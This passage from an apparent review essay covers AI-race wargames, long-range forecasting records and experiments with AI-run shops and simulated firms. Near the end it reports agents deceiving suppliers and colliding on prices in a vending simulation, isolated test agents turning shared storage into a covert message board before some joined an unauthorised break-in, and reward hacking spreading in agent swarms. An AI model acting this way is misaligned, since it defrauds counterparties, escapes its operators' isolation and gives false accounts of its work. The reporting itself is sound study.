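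The players first had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company had what it claimed. They could not easily tell, and wanted the government to be able to check for itself. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving the companies sensitive or even classified data.

Players disagreed most over what coming second would mean. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, which would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to trade some of the lead over China for an understanding with it. Players' positions also depended on how much time they thought was left, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI.

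A made-up example shows why this belief has so much influence. Suppose a government rates the harm from a rival's permanent lead at 100, and the harm from a lead it could later close at 10. Sabotaging the rival's data centres would cut the rival's chance of getting there first from 50 to 30 per cent, but would carry a 5 per cent risk of a war, whose harm it rates at 200. The expected harm from war is therefore 10. Sabotage would reduce the expected harm from a rival's lead by 20 if leads are permanent and by 2 if they are not, so it is worthwhile only if the government puts the chance of a permanent lead above about 44 per cent. Two advisers who agreed on everything else, but put that chance at 40 and 50 per cent, would give opposite advice. The players had two hours to judge whether a lead would be permanent, a question economists have not settled.

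*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a commentator's account of another RAND crisis exercise, suggests that fear tends to drive decisions when an opportunity seems to be closing. In the exercise, American spies are losing their access to Chinese networks because a new Chinese AI is repairing the flaws they relied on. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecoms companies, and nobody can prove who is responsible. Across six sessions, many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and some raised the idea of stealing the model. They admitted that they knew little about what it could do. The result is worrying, but it is partly built into the scenario, which gives players a shrinking opportunity and asks what they would do with it, and the players faced no risk of a real war.

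The belief could be dangerous even if it is false. In a game-theory model from RAND, governments weigh the expected gains from being first against risks such as losing control of AI. The results suggest that they will keep accelerating until they can coordinate on the basis of a shared understanding of those risks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry harder to disrupt, by analogy with the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the example above, if better protection meant that sabotage cut the rival's chance only from 50 to 45 per cent, sabotage would be worth just 5 even against a permanent lead, and an attack would no longer be worthwhile.

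### Choices that only appear in play

The most useful results tend to be practical problems that the designers did not explicitly write into the story. Smith and colleagues ran a crisis exercise called "Robot Insurgency" four times in 2025. It begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own are responsible and have started taking over factories.

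During the first turn, the players realised that the sensible response depended on who had launched the attack, and that the possible responses were incompatible. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks, and preparing for war would make that almost impossible. They therefore valued quickly identifying the attacker and taking steps that would be right in any case, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres. They also found no good way to shut down only the dangerous machines. The government would need to know which systems were in use and would depend on their makers, many of them foreign companies.

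The choice of players affects what comes up in an exercise. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places in those four runs, and current or former officials filled the other 17. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. A group like that can find a gap in a plan, but its choices are weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would do.

RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a report on seven "Societal Warfare" games, covers a Chinese campaign that exploits Americans' anger over lost jobs and unsafe AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players concluded that such propaganda works more because its targets already distrust the government and the AI companies than because it is convincing. If so, retraining workers and making credible safety commitments would help defend against it.

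The exercises most relevant to how companies and states would change are the 26 in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal impacts. RAND ran them between April 2025 and May 2026 using two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". The players included business and civil-society leaders and former officials from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. They expected income tax revenue to shrink just as people needed more support. They repeatedly worried that a few AI companies would become powerful enough to resist oversight and influence politics. They found no good answer on China, since adopting AI quickly could destabilise the country and adopting it slowly could mean falling behind.

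These worries largely match those of Korinek, Kulveit and the other theorists, but the agreement is weak confirmation because RAND's stories started from an economic crisis caused by AI, and people who follow the subject have probably met the arguments before. The proposals are more informative because they concern timing. RAND recommends emergency spending that lawmakers approve in advance and that starts automatically when job losses pass a set level, since a legislature that waited for the crisis might argue for months while the losses mounted. It also recommends plans for dealing with a dominant AI company, from sharing information up to emergency intervention, and international coordination on AI taxes so that companies can't avoid them by moving.

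In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day exercise on possible futures for AI and national security. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the resulting CIGI report, calls its findings preliminary and recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, because they are increasingly plausible, could come soon and would have severe effects. The exercise can support the claim about severity, but the claims about plausibility and timing need evidence about AI itself, because discussing a scenario doesn't show that it is likely or close.

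All these exercises show how existing institutions might cope with the arrival of advanced AI, but very little about what would replace them. In the Principals Committee games, for example, players hold today's offices, work with today's laws and agencies, and face a crisis a year or so away. Emergency measures sometimes outlast the emergency, however. The United States began withholding income tax from most people's pay in 1943 to help finance the war, and still does. If a government bypassed its normal procedures because it feared losing a race to AGI, some of the shortcuts could well become permanent.

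## Expert forecasts and the record of long-range prediction

Scenarios and crisis exercises don't come with probabilities, so some researchers ask panels of experts to estimate them. These estimates are judgements, even though a percentage looks firmer than a story. How much weight they deserve depends on what the researchers asked and how well people have predicted the distant future before.

### What panels expect from AI

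The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests) and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that little earlier work had systematically mapped what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public expect from AI.

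LEAP panellists forecast where AI will rank in 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, as a "technology of the decade", and the rise of humans at level 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters both expected a larger impact in spring 2026 than they had nine months before. In the next round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), both groups thought AI was more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050.

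Economists expect much less upheaval in the growth figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 560 people between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or in policy, 38 forecasters with strong records, and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, yet expected the US economy to grow by only 2.5 per cent a year. Typical official and private forecasts are 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run. Growing at 2.5 per cent instead of 2.0 for 25 years would make the economy about 13 per cent larger. Respondents also expected a slightly smaller share of adults to be working or looking for work, which an ageing population would explain.

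These medians are far below explosive growth of 30 per cent a year, but they would hardly move if one economist in ten expected such growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also reports that experts forecast substantial economic effects if AI progress were "rapid" and AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. So the modest headline figure partly reflects doubt that such AI will arrive soon.

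Respondents had to choose between three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. The lack of an option for less progress was a fair complaint about the survey, but METR's November results suggest that public models are now close to the software part of the slow scenario, at least on test tasks, which are tidier than freelance jobs. Respondents answered before those results came out, so their forecasts may already be out of date.

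A question's wording can also change what a forecast means. An early LEAP question asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each scenario fitted best. The institute first reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. But a panellist who was certain that progress would end up on the border between moderate and rapid might expect the panel to split 60 to 40, without thinking there was a 40 per cent chance of rapid progress. After readers explained the error, the institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

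### Few questions about companies and governments

LEAP's recent rounds have covered robotics, the economy, security and geopolitics, AI research, timelines and major risks. The round most relevant to the future of companies included questions about technology companies' valuations and hiring, and is reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. But valuations and hiring are weak evidence of who makes a company's decisions.

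The questions on Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts, have a similar gap. Its best-known long-range AI questions are about when general AI will arrive. Typical questions in a 2026 contest were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares. Another contest included a question about whether an American state or an EU country would restrict data centres, which concerns one government decision but not how governments work.

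Expert panels have given probabilities for hardly any of the predictions made by Imas, Hanson, Patel or Kulveit, though they could do so for some. For example, a panel could estimate the chance that any large economy will allow a company without a human director by 2035, or the share of rich countries' revenue that will come from corporate taxes in 2040. Anyone could later check these estimates against what happened.

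### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The best evidence on very long-range forecasts about states comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Forecasters in both years gave the probability that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly declare that it had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

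Tetlock and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose one of ten countries gets nuclear weapons. A forecaster who gives all ten a 0 per cent chance gets an average Brier score of 0.10, where lower is better. One who knows the overall rate and gives each country 10 per cent does slightly better, at 0.09. A third gives 60 per cent to the right country and 5 per cent to each of the others, and scores about 0.02. A good score on rare events therefore requires identifying which countries are more likely to get the weapons.

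Forecasters could easily beat a coin toss, since most borders and most countries' nuclear status didn't change. So Tetlock and colleagues compared them with two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that predicts the rate at which changes actually happened, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Forecast | No change | Actual average rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
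| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

People beat both rules even at 25 years. On nuclear weapons, specialists also beat other well-informed people. At 25 years, the specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to changes that happened and 9 per cent to those that didn't. When they gave a change more than a 50 per cent chance, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-specialists. Expertise on borders and secession gave no advantage, and errors there grew about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. Averaging many people's forecasts helped, most of all at 25 years.

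Most forecasters also raised their probabilities too little as the period got longer. A constant risk of 10 per cent every five years amounts to a 41 per cent risk over 25 years. A similar mistake in an AI survey would make the answers for 2030 and 2050 look more consistent than they are.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could choose only multiples of 10 per cent, so 65 per cent of their answers were zero. The researchers deliberately picked slow-moving subjects, and the period was fairly calm. The only new nuclear powers in the data were India, Pakistan and North Korea. The study is still good evidence that some people can make useful 25-year forecasts about states, but it concerns verifiable events in a period when most things stayed the same.

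The specialists also thought nuclear war was less likely than the non-specialists did, and scored better because none happened. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-specialists. One disaster can reverse a ranking that took decades to build, which makes it harder to use track records to choose between optimists and pessimists about AI.

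### The record of futurists

Futurists mostly make predictions without probabilities, so checking them takes more judgement. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967, based on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Open Philanthropy (2017), a funder now called Coefficient Giving, described the book's list of 100 technology predictions as perhaps its easiest part to evaluate. Richard Albright evaluated the list in 2002 and judged that fewer than half of the predictions had come true in time. But about 80 per cent of those on computing and communications were correct, because costs kept falling steadily, as the forecasts had assumed.

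Assessments of Ray Kurzweil's predictions vary widely. One often repeated count has 115 of 147 correct and another 12 off by a year or two, which together make 86 per cent. Stuart Armstrong, dissatisfied with such ratings, picked ten predictions for 2009 at random in *Assessing Kurzweil* and found five to some extent true, four to some extent false and one impossible to classify. Volunteers then rated more of the 2009 predictions, and their results were also about evenly divided. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that volunteers found more than half of the predictions for 2019 strongly wrong. Kurzweil made both sets of predictions in 1999, so his accuracy seems to have fallen when he predicted twenty years ahead instead of ten.

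The exact percentages deserve little weight. A commenter in *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* objects that volunteers in the 2019 exercise chose which questions to answer, so the totals depend partly on their choices. A hit rate also means little unless one knows how hard the predictions were. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which is unimpressive because the question is so easy.

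The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed many futurists and rated most of the famous ones far below their reputations. Luu was more impressed by Microsoft's former leaders. Their dates were too vague to score, but they were strikingly accurate about which technologies would matter, and Luu credits their deep knowledge of the field and their discussions with others who shared it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, judged futurists more favourably in a 2022 essay called "The track record of futurists seems … fine". Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly about what counts as a correct prediction.

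Even a precise numerical forecast can be hard to judge right or wrong. Open Philanthropy's review of forecasts made at least ten years ahead includes a 1980 prediction that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. It reached about 6.1 billion, which is close, but nobody had said beforehand how large an error would be acceptable. Sometimes the data needed to check a forecast are secret or no longer collected.

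### Why institutions are harder to forecast than technologies

Technologies aren't easy to forecast either. By mid-2025, 38 questions from a 2022 tournament on long-term risks had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology. But forecasters of technology usually have something to measure, such as the cost of computing, and often a long trend to extend.

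There are fewer such measures for institutions. If a law requires a human director and the director approves whatever the AI suggests, people will disagree about who runs the company. The claim that the state no longer needs its citizens is even vaguer. A researcher could measure tax revenue or the number of soldiers, but each captures only part of the claim, and a government might score high on one and low on the other.

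Comparable cases are also scarce. Tetlock's forecasters could draw on decades of border disputes and nuclear programmes, but nobody has seen a country in which machines do nearly all the work. The forecast therefore depends largely on which past cases the forecaster chooses for comparison.

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict, and researchers call such forecasts performative. If a finance ministry believes that AI will halve its income tax revenue, it may introduce other taxes in time, and the forecast will look wrong because the ministry acted on it. Other forecasts may come true because people believe them. The players in RAND's exercises who thought the first country with AGI would keep its lead wanted the government to race, and a real government with that belief could start the race it feared. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that the usual scoring rules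 may not reward honesty when the forecast affects the outcome.

Good forecasters can allow for some of these reactions. One 1997 forecaster quoted by Tetlock and colleagues judged that several Middle Eastern countries had the means to build a bomb, but that "the Israelis and USA are watching". That reasoning worked because the forecaster knew the governments involved and how they had behaved before. Predicting how a ministry will react is much harder if AI runs it.

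### Making long-range forecasts easier to check

Conditional questions separate disagreements about AI from disagreements about society. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both put an 18 per cent chance on a nuclear-armed North Korea within ten years. The first gives the regime a 20 per cent chance of surviving, and a 90 per cent chance of getting the bomb if it does. The second gives it a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and a 20 per cent chance of getting the bomb if it does. The regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so their overall forecasts get the same poor Brier score of 0.67. On the conditional question, the first scores 0.01 and the second 0.64, so the first would have been the better source of advice about the weapons programme.

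In a pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters conditional questions about how society would fare under several hypothetical paths for AI's abilities. A group of 18 is large enough to test whether such questions work, but too small to show what experts in general believe. The answers also don't isolate AI's effect, because a world with very capable AI in 2030 would probably differ in other ways too, such as having looser regulation.

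Signposts give earlier feedback on long-range forecasts. Someone who expects automated firms by 2040 should be able to name an event they expect by 2028, and should lose credibility if it doesn't happen. But the early event can be only weakly linked to the long-range forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected AI to match humans before 2030 also tended to expect higher scores on AI tests in 2025, but a person could expect the same scores and still think human-level AI was far off. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts thought human extinction from AI this century was much more likely than superforecasters did. The two groups did equally well on the early questions, so those results couldn't show which group to trust on extinction.

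The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare disasters. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance gets a Brier score of 0.980, and one who gave it 0.1 per cent gets almost the same, 0.998. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same forecasters would get 4.6 and 6.9. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score when the aim is to avoid missing catastrophes.

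Researchers can also put the same question to different kinds of forecaster. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares expert forecasts with those of the Metaculus crowd and three AI systems. The group consists of political scientists who monitor American democracy, so this is one of the few comparisons about how a state is governed, but it has expert forecasts for only six events. Agreement between methods supports a forecast only if the methods are independent, and an AI system that reads the news may be repeating the experts.

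### How good AI forecasters have become

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. On its logarithmic scale, a 20-point gap means roughly that one team gave 22 per cent more probability to what actually happened. The professionals led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, but by spring 2026 their lead over 99 questions was down to 1.25 (Metaculus, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put it at 0.26, a gap well within chance variation. Professionals still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so the good results come from a few systems.

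AI systems also came first, second and fifth against a wider field in the summer's Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The developer of the winning system had spent less than 150 hours on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, led to a sharper dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that this compared continuously improving AI with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells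 superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

Another objection is that the systems on ForecastBench had access to prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could look like a skilled forecaster by copying the price. This matters for long-range questions about institutions, because few markets cover them.

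By August, even de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thought language models were close to matching the best human forecasters, having written a year earlier that they couldn't compete. The evidence for this is good on questions that resolve within months, but there is almost none on questions that take decades. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an edge over periods of years, but says competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

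Developers improve AI forecasting systems by running them on past questions with the data available at the time and correcting their errors. This works for thousands of short-range questions, but a system trained on recent text has already been exposed to what happened after 1997. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* is sceptical of claims of parity with human forecasters that rest on such replays, since information about the outcome can leak in. A model trained only on text from before 1997 could be tested fairly on Tetlock's questions, though it would have much less training data.

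Short forecasting contests also reward the assumption that little will change. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sound advice for a question about the next three months, and it would have worked well for predicting most borders between 1997 and 2022. But in a forecast of what companies will look like after AI can do all their work, following it more or less assumes that they will stay much the same, which is the point in dispute.

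AI forecasters could still help with the questions that panels have neglected. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, an AI company, can produce one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Researchers could ask hundreds of conditional questions about company law, tax revenue and the size of armies, and repeat them every month. Within a year or two, they could start checking the answers against the earliest indicators.

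## Experiments with organisations made of AI agents

Forecasters can also get early evidence by building small versions of the organisations they are forecasting. Since 2025, several groups have put AI agents in charge of a shop, a café or a simulated company and recorded what happened. These trials are the closest thing to a direct test of the fully automated firm, although most still rely on people to stock shelves, sign leases and step in when something goes wrong.

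### An AI shopkeeper and its AI boss

In spring 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, looked for suppliers, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Staff from Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI by having it run businesses, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

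The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It probably failed to learn partly because it could not process the shop's whole history at once and had to rely on its own notes.

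For a second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It also gave Claudius a web browser, software to track customers, and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* report on this phase (December 2025) says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Anthropic had also given Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale. Anthropic suspects that Cash did not help the shop make money and may have held it back.

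Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. This is a problem for Patel's idea of replacing Google's middle managers with copies of one chief executive. The copies might understand each other perfectly, but they would also tend to miss the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues have the same fear about AI checkers.

Two more ordinary changes worked better. Anthropic made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which led to higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic also added a third agent that only designed and ordered merchandise. Much of the improvement therefore came from procedures and a clear division of work, which human firms also rely on.

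The agents still needed a lot of help. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Claudius also offered a staff member a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who were also given a machine to test, talked it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic blames the models' training to be helpful, which it says led them to run the business like a friend who wants to be nice.

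### A simulated year of business

A simulation can test many models under the same conditions. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. According to Epoch AI's short guide to the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, this version added dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

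As of September 2026, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, had turned its starting $500 into an average of $15,515. That is about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach. The estimate isn't based on results from people who played the game.

Newer models do not always score higher. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, against $11,182 for the older Opus 5. The older model's margin of error was about $2,100, so the difference may be chance, but any improvement in running a business was too small to detect in six runs.

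### Shops that anyone can walk into

Andon Labs has also opened a physical shop in San Francisco, on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) quotes co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying that the company's vision is to automate "every part of the organization", and that the parts that fail show how far off that is.

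Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the shop's brand, picked its stock and hired its staff. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the shop had made sales but no profit by August. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so Stan's title is a little misleading. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

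A café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona had different problems. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that in the café's first weeks Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. Andon Labs later upgraded Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but the café was still losing money in November. *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, reports that Mona had noticed unsold pastries going to waste in the summer and had stopped ordering any fresh food. The only thing left to eat was a chocolate ball wrapped in plastic, so office workers and families who came in at lunchtime left without eating.

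Mona had cut waste almost to nothing while the café's sales fell. This is a small example of Gwern's problem of misleading internal measures. The threat of bankruptcy did not correct it because the owner was willing to keep paying.

In the latest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December, three models each thought up and launched five real online businesses without any human help. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, and the ability to create further agents. The businesses could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers, and had to offer something that people could not get by asking a chatbot.

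| Model | Sales from five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All fifteen models lost money, and Astra ranked first without selling anything because it spent less than the others. A new business normally spends money on finding customers long before those customers pay it back, so a ranking by profit after 77 hours favours models that do nothing. Claude's eleven sales are probably a better sign of business ability than Astra's smaller loss.

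### Simulated companies and markets

*TheAgentCompany*, a test set published by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in December 2024, simulates a software company with its own code, files and chat system. Agents received 175 tasks in areas such as engineering, finance and personnel, and could ask questions of colleagues played by other AI models. In the first results, the best agent finished 24 per cent of the tasks without help. One agent that could not find the right colleague on the chat system gave another user that colleague's name. The models tested are now two years old, so the score is out of date. The test also put a single agent into a company that was already set up, so even a perfect score would show only that AI could do the jobs, not that a group of agents could set up the company and keep it running.

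Market experiments bear on a different forecast, that cheap agents will make it easier to buy work from outside than to do it in-house. In July 2026 Andon Labs had three models compete on the same street in a vending simulation and let them email each other under pseudonyms. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. One model broke its agreements 11 times, another twice and the third once.

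Andon Labs ran the competition again in September with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Competing reduced every model's earnings. GPT-6 Sol, the winner, averaged $10,530, compared with $14,428 when it had no competitors. Andon Labs found no collusion, but it did find that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

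This behaviour would undo some of the savings that Shahidi and colleagues expect from AI agents. A supplier that has to assume a buyer's agent may be lying about other suppliers' prices will spend more on checking and contracts, which are the transaction costs that agents are supposed to reduce. Collusion would hurt buyers more directly. Hadfield and Koh review earlier simulations in which independent pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level, and point to evidence from German petrol stations, which began using pricing software in 2017.

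Agents could also make bargains harder to reach. Hadfield and Koh note that people often get better terms by bargaining through someone less desperate for a deal, and that owners can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human negotiator's. Suppose a seller would accept $80 and a buyer would pay $100. Any price in between leaves both better off, with a combined gain of $20. If each owner instructs an agent to hold out for at least $15 of that gain, no price satisfies both and the $20 is lost. It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. Hadfield and Koh found few tests of how agents behave in groups as of 2025, and the simulated street had only three sellers.

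### When more agents help

None of the shops had more than a few agents, so they are better evidence about competence and memory than about coordination. The evidence on coordination comes from experiments that vary the number of agents, and Imas and colleagues cite two from 2025. Cemri and colleagues found that teams of agents failed on between 41 and 87 per cent of tasks because agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when they handed work over, or checked results badly. These failure rates alone don't show that a team did worse than a single agent would have. Kim and colleagues made that comparison, and found that adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 per cent on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Groups with no coordination also magnified early errors by up to 17 times.

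Kim and colleagues found the opposite on financial analysis, where one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. A team with a central coordinator did about 80 per cent better than a single agent. Both studies used models that are now at least a year old, so the figures have probably changed, but the difference between the two kinds of task has a simple explanation that doesn't depend on the model.

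If an agent gets each step of a 100-step job right 99 per cent of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result, the job succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. Splitting the job among more agents adds handovers, where further errors can occur. More agents can help with a problem that needs a single good idea. If each agent has a 1-in-2,000 chance of finding it and 10,000 try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent. The firm also has to recognise the right answer among 10,000 attempts, so this works only where answers are easy to check.

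Mathematics fits the second case well, because a computer can check a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about a century of continuous work. No human organisation has hired, briefed and disbanded a workforce of that size so quickly, so on this point the forecasts based on copying workers already look right.

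The result is weaker evidence that AI agents coordinate well. Imas and colleagues quote Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who said later that month that coordination between agents accounts for less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs and the rest comes from single agents that can work for longer. Brown also said that when OpenAI trains agents together, they easily settle into working separately and never learn to divide the labour.

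Large teams can be worthwhile even when coordination is poor. Ord estimates that a team of 10,000 would produce between about 80 and 520 times as much as one agent, so each agent would contribute about 5 per cent or less of what it could do alone. A company that wanted the cheapest possible output would never build such a team, but one that wanted an answer this week might. Large swarms can therefore appear long before coordination ability reaches the level at which Imas and colleagues expect a giant firm. Research, software testing and the search for new drug candidates seem the likeliest places, since many attempts can run side by side. Swarms seem less suited to running a café, which can try only one menu a day and gets slow, ambiguous feedback on it.

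### Whether copies make a loyal workforce

Agents have sometimes coordinated impressively on things nobody asked them to do. Imas and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a shared store of software and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many of them based on false beliefs about how the test was scoring them. About 700 of the agents then took part in an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Patel considers the free sharing of knowledge one of the main advantages of a firm made of copies, but these agents spread a mistake, which led to a crime that no owner wanted.

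Dishonesty can spread in the same way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reports experiments on whether agents learn from one another to cheat, meaning to get credit for work they haven't really done. Agents that seldom cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents went on to cheat in new tasks.

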